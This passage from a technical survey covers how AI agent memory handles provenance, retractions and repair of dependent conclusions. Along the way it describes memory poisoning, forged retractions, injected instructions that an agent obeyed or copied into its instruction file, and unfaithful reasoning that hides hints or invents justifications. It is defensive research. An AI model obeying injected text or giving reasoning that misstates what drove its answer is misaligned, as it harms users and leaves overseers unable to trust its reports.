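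Adding the words back as a label was less effective. An "unverified" tag on Mem0's record reduced grants from 72% to between 28 and 52%. Telling the models not to trust the memory stopped the wrong grants, but they then referred every request to a person, even when the memory was correct. In a further test, three of the models were given access to a reliable staff directory and made the right decision every time.

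The same thing happened without an attacker. In some sessions Alice had been an administrator, but the company had revoked that role in another session that never reached the store. The agent then granted 69% of requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem. When the revocation was in the same session as the original remark, both products updated the record and the agent granted no improper requests. A retraction notice therefore works well if it reaches the store together with the statement it corrects, though Kwon used only four sessions for each condition.

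An injected instruction can go through the same stages. A note that a web page asked for copies of release notices could become "Release notices go to this address". If the user then warns the agent about the web page, nothing connects the warning with the note. Gadgil and colleagues saw an instruction gain authority in a similar way. GPT-5.2 copied the instruction to install the outdated package from a reference file into the main instruction file, which every later session loads automatically, although it didn't install the package itself.

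One remedy is to make each note inherit the sources of everything it condenses. In *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026), a summary keeps every source tag from its inputs, so rewriting can add an untrusted source but never remove one. *MemLineage* (2026) applies a related rule across sessions: an entry with an outside ancestor can count as trusted only if every step from that ancestor passes a set threshold. The agent may not base a sensitive action on an entry that fails. The drawback is that a summary of ten sources is suspect if any one of them is.

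An agent that knows a record's source may also still act on it after it is revoked if the store keeps returning it. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) reports that each of five major memory systems sometimes returned revoked policies in ordinary searches. Agents acted on these policies even when the prompt explicitly prohibited it. Querying the same store again didn't provide an independent check. The paper proposes a filter between the store and the agent that withholds any record it can confirm is revoked.

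### Signs that the reasoning leaves out

If a model's internal state shows that it has just read an injected instruction, software could act before the instruction reaches any notes. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on eight open-weight models, from Qwen3.5-2B to the current 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi-K3. They trained each probe on the model's state just before it responded, to tell whether the latest tool result contained an injection.

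The best probes scored a turn with an injection higher than a turn without one 93 to 98% of the time. This held for tasks, attacks and agent instructions not included in training. The researchers chose each model's best layer using the same test cases, so the figures are slightly inflated.

Yet several of these models often obeyed the injections. Dong and colleagues read the models' reasoning in 634 turns where the probe had detected an injection, and found two main kinds of failure. Either the model never mentioned the risk in its reasoning, or it recognised the risk but followed the instruction anyway. An agent's reasoning therefore does not reliably show whether it has encountered an injected instruction.

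When the probe's score was high, the researchers' software then started the model's reasoning with a short warning about injected instructions, and kept doing so for the next three turns. On difficult cases, attack success fell from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero for Qwen3.5-27B. The larger model's score on ordinary tasks fell only from 92.4% to 89.7%.

This is good evidence that injected instructions can be detected as they arrive, but weaker evidence that they can be withdrawn later. The probe targeted an injection in the most recent tool result, not the influence of an instruction from 30 turns earlier or of a note the agent had rewritten in its own words. A probe might also confuse injected instructions with honest corrections. For Qwen3-8B, the description that best matched the probe's signal was that a tool's output contained a directive about how to respond, and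 a genuine recall notice on a release page would also fit that description.

### Forged retractions

Every method of withdrawal gives whoever can trigger it the power to remove true premises as well as false ones. Suppose the scan at turn 4 had covered the right library and found a serious flaw. An attacker who wants the library in the product may only need to claim that the scan covered a different library to make the agent set the true report aside. An agent that follows the AGM success postulate must accept that claim.

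The damage from a forged retraction depends on the rule that uses the retracted report. If company policy requires a passing scan, the agent still can't approve the library and has to scan again. If the policy permits any library without a known flaw, retracting the report removes the only obstacle to approval. Rules that require evidence of safety therefore withstand forged retractions better than rules that only check for known problems. An attacker can also forge the withdrawal of an instruction, for instance with a false message that the user no longer wants to approve emails before the agent sends them.

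The model may be a poor judge of which retractions to accept. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answer 2,500 multiple-choice questions, then answer again after seeing answers from six simulated colleagues. When all six gave the same wrong answer, the models abandoned 62.9% of their correct answers for wrong ones, up from 15.6% when the colleagues disagreed. When all six gave the right answer, the models corrected 51.5% of their wrong answers, a smaller increase from 32.7%.

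Part of this gap may arise because a model can only correct an answer it first got wrong, and the questions it got wrong were probably harder. The colleagues also gave no reasons, and reasons would have helped most with hard questions. The models differed greatly, and Gemma 2 9B hardly responded to either kind of group.

Job titles did not help models tell good advice from bad. In the group that disagreed, giving one colleague a title such as "team leader" raised the rate of harmful changes from 15.6% to 20.6% and slightly lowered the rate of beneficial ones. Asking the models to reflect before settling on an answer made them less likely to change their answers, which would block genuine retractions along with forged ones.

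### Ranking sources and capping trust

Software could decide whose retractions count, as MemTX does with its authority scores. A fixed ranking can't respond when a trusted source becomes untrustworthy, so *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) adjusts each source's score according to its behaviour. In a test where a source wrote normally and then began inserting contradictions, its score fell by 72%. However, the score falls only after the bad entries arrive, so a source with a good record could still get one forged retraction accepted.

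Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, studied a stricter rule. The memory gives every report a reliability *r* between 0 and 1, where

*r* = min(trust in the source, confidence of the wording).

Confident wording can never raise a report's reliability score above the limit for its source, which matters because an attacker controls the wording. When a language model estimated reliability from wording alone, it gave false claims an average score of 0.96 if they were written in an authoritative style, compared with 0.25 if they were hedged.

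The memory then updates its belief by Bayes' rule. If only two values are possible, a report with reliability *r* multiplies the odds of the value it supports by *r*/(1 − *r*). A reliability of 0.9 multiplies the odds by 9, 0.5 leaves them unchanged, and 0.2 divides them by 4. Repeating a claim through a source with a limit below 0.5 therefore lowers the probability the memory assigns to it. In a simulation, four trusted reports established a true value, and an attacker with a limit of 0.2 then sent false reports. The table shows how often the attacker changed the belief, in per cent.

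| How the memory settles conflicts | 1 false report | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The newest report wins | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The majority wins | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trust depends on wording | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trust capped by source | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cap stopped working once the attacker's source had a limit above about 0.55. It also failed completely when false reports came through a trusted tool that had taken in the attacker's data, because the memory gave those reports the tool's high limit. Tracing each report back to its original source restored the protection in the simulation, but the simulation assigned every source the right limit from the start. Singh did not build a system that does this tracing.

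The most serious drawback of a cap is that it blocks true corrections from low-ranked sources. When Singh sent accurate corrections through a source with a cap of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54% on average, and to 21% when there were many conflicting reports. Under the formula, each such correction more than halves the odds of the true value. The library agent could have this problem if the first report of a flaw came from a public forum comment.

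These tests replace one value with another, so they are only indirect evidence about notices that remove a premise without replacing it. They do suggest that a low-ranked notice should prompt the agent to check the premise, without withdrawing it or counting against its withdrawal. Xiong and colleagues' TRACE system already works partly this way, since a model checks each suspected conflict against the original observations before an old record loses its standing. But TRACE can apply an explicit revocation directly, and a forged retraction would probably take that form.

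A tool result can be checked mechanically. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) defends against attackers who add false entries to an agent's record of its own reasoning, such as a note that it has already validated a source. The defence compares the record with what the agent executed. In the paper's tests, it reduced attack success to zero and blocked no legitimate entries. A similar log of what the agent executed could settle a dispute over the scan at turn 4, if it recorded which library the scanner had examined.

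An agent can't check an order against the world in this way. A log can show that a line came from a web page and not from the user, but not whether the user would want the agent to follow it. Where the log is missing or the source is ambiguous, the agent has to suspend the order and ask the user through a channel that the disputed text could not have altered.

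## How much must be withdrawn, and which links must be recorded

Once an agent accepts that the scan covered the wrong library, it can withdraw everything that drew on the scan report, or only the conclusions that no longer hold. The claim that the library is actively maintained drew on the report, but the release page still supports it, so the agent would withdraw it under the first policy and keep it under the second. Withdrawing everything is safer because the agent doesn't have to judge any conclusion first. Withdrawing selectively is closer to the AGM idea of minimal change, but the agent needs to know which conclusions still stand.

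In *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) calculate the loss from withdrawing too little and from withdrawing too much in a small invented case. An agent runs two projects and a joint release that needs both. Its notes record whether the first project is finished and whether the second has a valid audit receipt, each with an even chance of being true. A wrong decision about either project carries a loss of 1/4, and a wrong decision about the release carries a loss of 1/2. The receipt then turns out to be invalid. If the agent keeps its notes unchanged, its expected loss is 1/4. If it resets both projects, it repeats finished work half the time, and its expected loss is 1/8. If it changes only the receipt entry, it loses nothing. Withdrawing too much is the smaller mistake here, but it would be the larger one if repeating the finished project carried a high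 enough loss.

### Withdrawing everything, then rebuilding part of it

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, start from the safer policy. Their system works in four steps:

1. When a source is no longer valid, the software follows the dependency records forward and takes the whole cascade out of use.
2. For each item, it looks for a way to rebuild it from what remains, such as rerunning a calculation or rewriting a summary.
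3. It chooses which items to rebuild.
4. It tests the rebuilt items and returns those that pass, provided that everything they need has also passed.

The third step is an optimisation problem. Let *wᵢ* be the value of rebuilding item *i* and *cᵢ* its cost. Let *xᵢ* be 1 if the software rebuilds the item and 0 if not, and let *vᵢ* be 1 if a rebuild is possible and 0 if not. The number λ sets how heavily cost counts. The software maximises

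Σ *wᵢxᵢ* − λ Σ *cᵢxᵢ*,

subject to *xᵢ* ≤ *vᵢ* for every item, and *xᵢ* ≤ *xⱼ* whenever item *i* needs the rebuilt version of item *j*.

Suppose a scan of the correct library has passed, and the agent can now rebuild three items. The values and costs below are invented, but λ is 0.3, as in the paper's main experiments.

| Item | Needs | Value | Cost | Value − 0.3 × cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of the library | Nothing else in the cascade | 1 | 4 | −0.2 |
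| Release plan | Approval | 3 | 2 | 2.4 |
| Newsletter entry about the library | Approval | 0.5 | 3 | −0.4 |

The release plan alone would score 2.4, but the agent can't rebuild it without the approval. The approval and the plan together score 2.2, all three items score 1.8, and the approval with the newsletter entry scores −0.6. The agent therefore rebuilds the approval and the plan. The newsletter entry stays out of use, even if it is entirely true, because rebuilding it as well would lower the score from 2.2 to 1.8.

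Large cascades have too many combinations to list. Zhao and colleagues show that the problem is equivalent to finding the minimum-weight cut that splits a network in two, which standard algorithms solve exactly. These algorithms don't work in general if the developer sets a hard limit on total weight.

MemoRepair was tested on records of tool use (ToolBench) and of long tasks that rely on memory (MemoryArena). Six memory systems without cascade repair left 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected items in use. MemoRepair left none, but this follows from its first step, so how much it put back is more informative. The table gives the share of potentially repairable items that returned to use, and MemoRepair's cost relative to attempting every possible rebuild.

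| Benchmark | What happened to the source | Rebuild everything possible (%) | MemoRepair (%) | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench | Deleted | 24.6 | 22.4 | 0.61 |
| ToolBench | Corrected | 48.8 | 45.1 | 0.57 |
| ToolBench | Tool or interface changed | 38.7 | 36.5 | 0.66 |
| MemoryArena | Deleted | 5.5 | 5.1 | 0.62 |
| MemoryArena | Corrected | 35.6 | 33.1 | 0.76 |
| MemoryArena | Tool or interface changed | 18.4 | 17.0 | 0.64 |

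MemoRepair recovered more than 90% of what rebuilding everything recovered. But even rebuilding everything recovered fewer than half the items, and none of the measures shows how many of the unrecovered items were correct.

The guarantee also assumes a complete provenance record. When Zhao and colleagues deleted 1% of the links at random, 17.7% of the cascade stayed in use, and deleting 5% left 61.8% in use. These figures are roughly what we would expect if the software could reach each item only through an unbroken chain of about 19 links. Missing links also caused almost all of Tether's unsafe publications.

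### Three ways to be affected

Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, doubt that the whole cascade is the right target. Suppose somebody corrects a fact *u*. Let *X⁻* and *X⁺* be the full set of facts before and after the correction, *Fᵥ*(*X*) the right answer to question *v* given those facts, and *yᵥ* the answer in the agent's memory. They define three sets:

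- Lineage: every stored conclusion *v* that depended on *u*, directly or indirectly, when the agent formed it.
- Changed answers: conclusions in the lineage for which *Fᵥ*(*X⁻*) ≠ *Fᵥ*(*X⁺*).
- Wrong memories: conclusions in the lineage for which *yᵥ* ≠ *Fᵥ*(*X⁺*).

Only the wrong memories need repair. In their main experiments, these made up about a quarter of the lineage.

A stored conclusion can be wrong even when a correction doesn't change the right answer, because the agent may have made a mistake when it first reached the conclusion. In one case, a project was ready to launch if at least two of four conditions held. Two did, but GPT-5.6 Luna stored "no". A later correction showed that a third condition also held. The right answer was "yes" both before and after the correction, but the stored "no" still needed repair.

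These definitions assume that a correction supplies a new value, but a retraction notice may only withdraw the old one. A stored "yes" that relied on the old value then needs repair because it is unjustified.

### Certificates

An agent can often find the wrong memories without recording their full lineage. Suppose a rule *f* derives a conclusion from several premises. A certificate is a subset of those premises whose current values guarantee the conclusion, whatever values the other premises take.

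Suppose the agent uses the rule "A or B" to decide whether the library is maintained, where A is the evidence from the scan report and B is the evidence from the release page. If both are true, either one alone is a certificate, and the agent might record only B. If A then fails, the agent does nothing, and its conclusion is still right. If B fails instead, the agent follows the link, derives the conclusion again from A, and records A as the new certificate. If both A and B are false from the start, the conclusion is "no", and its certificate must include both.

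With a rule that requires at least two of four conditions, any two true conditions are a certificate for "yes", and any three false ones are a certificate for "no". Suppose A, B and C are true, D is false, and the agent records A and B:

| Event | Conditions now true | What the agent does | Conclusion | Recorded certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A, B, C | Derives the conclusion | Yes | A, B |
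| C turns out to be false | A, B | Nothing, because C isn't recorded | Yes | A, B |
| A turns out to be false | B | Derives it again from all four | No | A, C, D |
| D turns out to be true | B, D | Derives it again from all four | Yes | B, D |

If an agent records a premise only when the conclusion would fail without it, its method has the flaw that Doyle found in Spohn's definition of a reason. At the start of this example, the agent would record nothing, so it would keep "yes" even if all three true conditions failed one after another.

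Minimal certificates resemble the minimal assumption sets in de Kleer's labels, except that the agent needs only one for each conclusion. The agent therefore avoids the exponential growth that comes from listing them all, but it must derive the conclusion again when that certificate fails.

Chae and colleagues prove that this method keeps every stored conclusion consistent with the current facts, in whatever order corrections arrive, under four conditions. The rules and their inputs must stay fixed. The agent must apply each rule correctly, and each record must contain a certificate. After a correction, the agent must re-derive every conclusion it reaches through the links, using all the premises in the rule. Any conclusion it doesn't reach still has an intact certificate, so the answer must be the same as before. The same reasoning applies when a premise outside the certificate becomes unknown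 instead of false.

The last condition is hard to meet because an agent that recorded only the scan report as support for "actively maintained" must still be able to find the release page after it retracts the report.

### Which links found the wrong memories

Chae and colleagues tested these ideas with a simulated supply-chain assistant. In each of 50 episodes, it received 24 facts about invented companies, six of them wrong, and each was checked 20 steps after it arrived. The assistant, which ran on either GPT-5.6 Luna or DeepSeek Flash, answered yes-or-no questions from these facts and stored its answers as premises for later questions. A separate call to a model then chose which stored items materially supported each answer.

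As the chains of reasoning grew from one level to five, the share of the lineage covered by DeepSeek Flash's chosen links fell from 68% to about half. Yet at every depth, following these links reached 95 to 100% of the wrong memories. The next table compares several ways of choosing links in runs where the agent repaired its memory as it went. Where two figures appear, the first is with Luna as the answering model and the second is with DeepSeek Flash.

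| Links recorded | Wrong memories reached (%) | Conclusions re-derived per episode | Wrong final answers per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| All true links | 100 | 10.8 | 0.02 / 0.00 |
| Chosen by DeepSeek Flash | 97 / 100 | 6.0 | 0.05 / 0.00 |
| One minimal certificate | 98 / 100 | 4.6 / 4.7 | 0.04 / 0.00 |
| Only premises the conclusion would fail without | 83 | 2.8 / 2.7 | 0.14 / 0.12 |
| Random, matched to the model's links | 64 / 66 | 6.6 / 6.7 | 0.21 / 0.19 |

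The random links matched the model's links in number and in how many were true, but reached only about two thirds of the wrong memories. The model did better because it almost always included a certificate. A developer therefore can't judge a dependency record just by counting its missing and false links. The model's links would look poor by MemoRepair's measure of how much of the cascade stays in use, since they missed 44 to 45% of the lineage. But random gaps are still dangerous, as deleting a tenth of the links from a complete record reduced the share of wrong memories reached to 85%.

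Chae and colleagues also tried a rule, adapted from another repair system, that keeps any conclusion with at least one untouched premise. It repaired nothing, because every conclusion drew on at least two premises. Correcting one premise always left another untouched, so the rule kept the conclusion whether or not the remaining premises were enough to support it.

The savings depend on redundant evidence and almost disappear in a chain of lookups. To find the country where the employer of the library's maintainer is based, an agent must look up the maintainer, then the employer, then the country. Each answer determines the next question, so the certificate must include every link. On public questions of this kind, 94 to 100% of the intermediate answers in the lineage changed after a correction. Recording only the links the model chose gave final accuracy within two percentage points of recording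 all of them, but saved little work, with 0.42 to 0.56 re-derivations per question compared with 0.46 to 0.61. The path from the scan to the approval and the Friday date is also such a chain. If a certificate for "actively maintained" cited the release page, the agent would not have to reconsider that conclusion, but it would still have to withdraw the plan to ship.

DeepSeek Flash also used about 100,000 tokens per episode to choose the links, but this saved only roughly 2,100 to 2,500 tokens of repair. Selective links would become worthwhile sooner if rechecking a conclusion meant running a slow security scan or interrupting a person.

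### Marking a conclusion as doubtful

An agent can keep a conclusion on record while marking it as doubtful or out of date. *PACMI* gives each memory one of four states: active, needs verification, historical only, or superseded. The state depends on the type of link. When new evidence replaces a record, that record becomes superseded, a claim it supported needs verification, and a decision that used the claim becomes historical only. For questions about the present, the software ranks memories lower as they move through these states. It keeps the original text so the agent can still explain what it previously believed.

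In a test with 100 cases and 300 questions, the full system answered every question about the past correctly, while a variant that didn't preserve history answered only 36% of them correctly. The benefit of following the cascade to other records was less clear. The full system made 3 errors overall and a version that changed only the directly outdated record made 11, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.057).

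That result is weak evidence against cascades, because the model could usually work out the consequences of the new evidence without them. Each case had only six old memories, and the model could read five records at a time, which nearly always included the new evidence. The benchmark also supplied the dependency links, always in the same two-step chain, and none of the downstream memories had alternative support. It therefore couldn't test how well the system would find links or avoid withdrawing memories that still had support.

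StateGraph keeps any conclusion that has other support, and it also distinguishes strict links from weak ones. Wang and colleagues call a link strict if the conclusion would fail without the premise, and weak if the premise supports the conclusion but isn't necessary for it. When a premise fails and no other support remains, a strict link makes the conclusion outdated, while a weak one makes it only uncertain. Because weak links are kept, a conclusion with redundant evidence still has its links recorded. But the published procedure continues only through strict links, so a plan that rests on a newly uncertain conclusion may keep its status.

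### Repairing memory or reading the sources again

If the original documents are short and still available, the agent may not need to store conclusions. Chu (2026), in *When Evidence Changes*, compared repairing a memory with rereading the current documents. Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B compiled medication lists from intensive-care records after somebody had revoked or replaced a document. Repairing only the affected memories used 5 to 10 times fewer tokens at that step than rebuilding the whole memory. But on records of a few hundred tokens, the complete process, including building and reading the memory, used 3.5 to 4.3 times as many tokens as rereading.

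Reusing memory saves tokens only if reading it takes fewer tokens than reading the documents. If memory takes *F* extra tokens to build and repair and saves *d* tokens per use, the savings equal the extra tokens after *F*/*d* uses. In one setup, *F* was 8,213 and *d* was 12.6, so this would have taken about 652 uses. In the other 11 setups with short records, *d* was negative, so memory used more tokens no matter how often it was reused. When Chu lengthened the records to about 10,000 tokens, memory used fewer tokens overall after 2 to 14 uses, partly because the models' extracts were cut off and left content out. Rereading only the documents relevant to the task used the fewest tokens at every length.

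The evidence on accuracy is less decisive. When one prescription changed, rereading produced the new dose for all 13 patients with both models, while repair did so for 8 or 9, depending on the model. The new dose was in the prompt every time repair missed it, so the model failed to use it. When the rest of the medication list also had to be right, rereading succeeded for 9 patients and repair for 8 with one model, and for 10 and 7 with the other. None of the four main tests in a planned follow-up was statistically significant.

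Rereading would suit the library agent, whose documents are short, but it wouldn't prompt the agent to revisit the Friday date or the email.

Finding an affected conclusion is also of little use if the model can't derive it again correctly. *MemShift* expresses this as a formula. Let *m* be the share of changed items that the memory fails to notice, *r* the share of the re-derived items that are right, and *a* the share of the unnoticed ones that are right anyway. Accuracy on the changed items is then

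(1 − *m*)*r* + *ma*.

The benchmark includes values that depend on a user's own definitions, such as who counts as an important contact. After a definition changed, a memory system that detected no changes had 7.5% of these values correct. One that detected nearly every change and used Qwen3.5-9B to re-derive the values had 6.7% correct. Current models are much better at re-deriving values. When the records changed and all the relevant ones were in view, Claude Sonnet 5.5 re-derived 94.4% of the changed values correctly and Claude Opus 5.5 91.7%, compared with 36.8% for Qwen3.5-9B. Dependency records are therefore more useful to a stronger model, provided it receives the necessary evidence.

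### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

Asking the model what it relied on is the easiest way to build a dependency record, but its answer may not describe what produced its conclusion. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) proposes a test that reverses a statement in the model's reasoning. If the conclusion doesn't change, the statement was irrelevant to it.

Models' stated reasoning often omits things that affected their answers. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that when experimenters planted a hint in the question, reasoning models mentioned relying on it less than 20% of the time, though it notes that these models are still more faithful than others. The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes reasoning that leaves out important parts of a decision, and models that answer "yes" both to whether X is greater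 than Y and to whether Y is greater than X. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) recounts an Anthropic study in which the older Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes invented plausible reasoning to support an answer it had been given.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step of a model's reasoning mattered. They had small Qwen3 models continue from just before and just after a step, 50 times each, and defined the step's importance as the change in the probability of reaching the original answer. In one maths problem, the first of two similar-looking remarks about a possible mistake did not change this probability, while the second raised it from about 52% to 94%. Other models that read the reasoning could only partly identify the important steps, even after training, and did worst when the final answer was correct.

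A correct answer doesn't show that the model followed its stated reasoning. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent relationship between whether an answer was correct and how faithful it was to that reasoning. Answers were less faithful when the model was less certain of them.

Chae and colleagues' data suggest how much this can harm a dependency record. When they kept only the true links that the answering model had cited, repair reached about 40% of the wrong memories, no better than expected from a random selection of about the same size. In the main tests, where a separate call that saw the conclusion and the rule chose the links, repair reached nearly all the wrong memories.

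To decide whether a conclusion still stands, the agent needs to know what justifies it, which may differ from what caused the model to write it. Suppose a planted comment persuaded the agent that the library is maintained, but the agent cited only the release page. If the page is sufficient evidence, the conclusion should survive the removal of the comment, and the unfaithful record does no harm. If the page only sounds sufficient, the conclusion will survive when it shouldn't. A developer can test for this by giving a fresh model only the cited premises and asking whether the conclusion follows. The test is most reliable when an explicit rule settles the matter, as the company's policy does, and least reliable for a loose judgement such as whether a library seems trustworthy.

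Even an accurate list of reasons can't include a record that doesn't exist yet. In *MemShift*, dependency lists built from the model's citations missed 16.9% of changed items after the underlying records changed and 32.4% after a definition changed, mostly because a new record later became relevant or an old one fell outside a time window. If the library agent concludes that there are no open security advisories, a new advisory can overturn that conclusion without changing anything the agent cited. Doyle's OUT-list can represent such a dependency, but the agent has to record in advance what kind of new information would overturn the conclusion.
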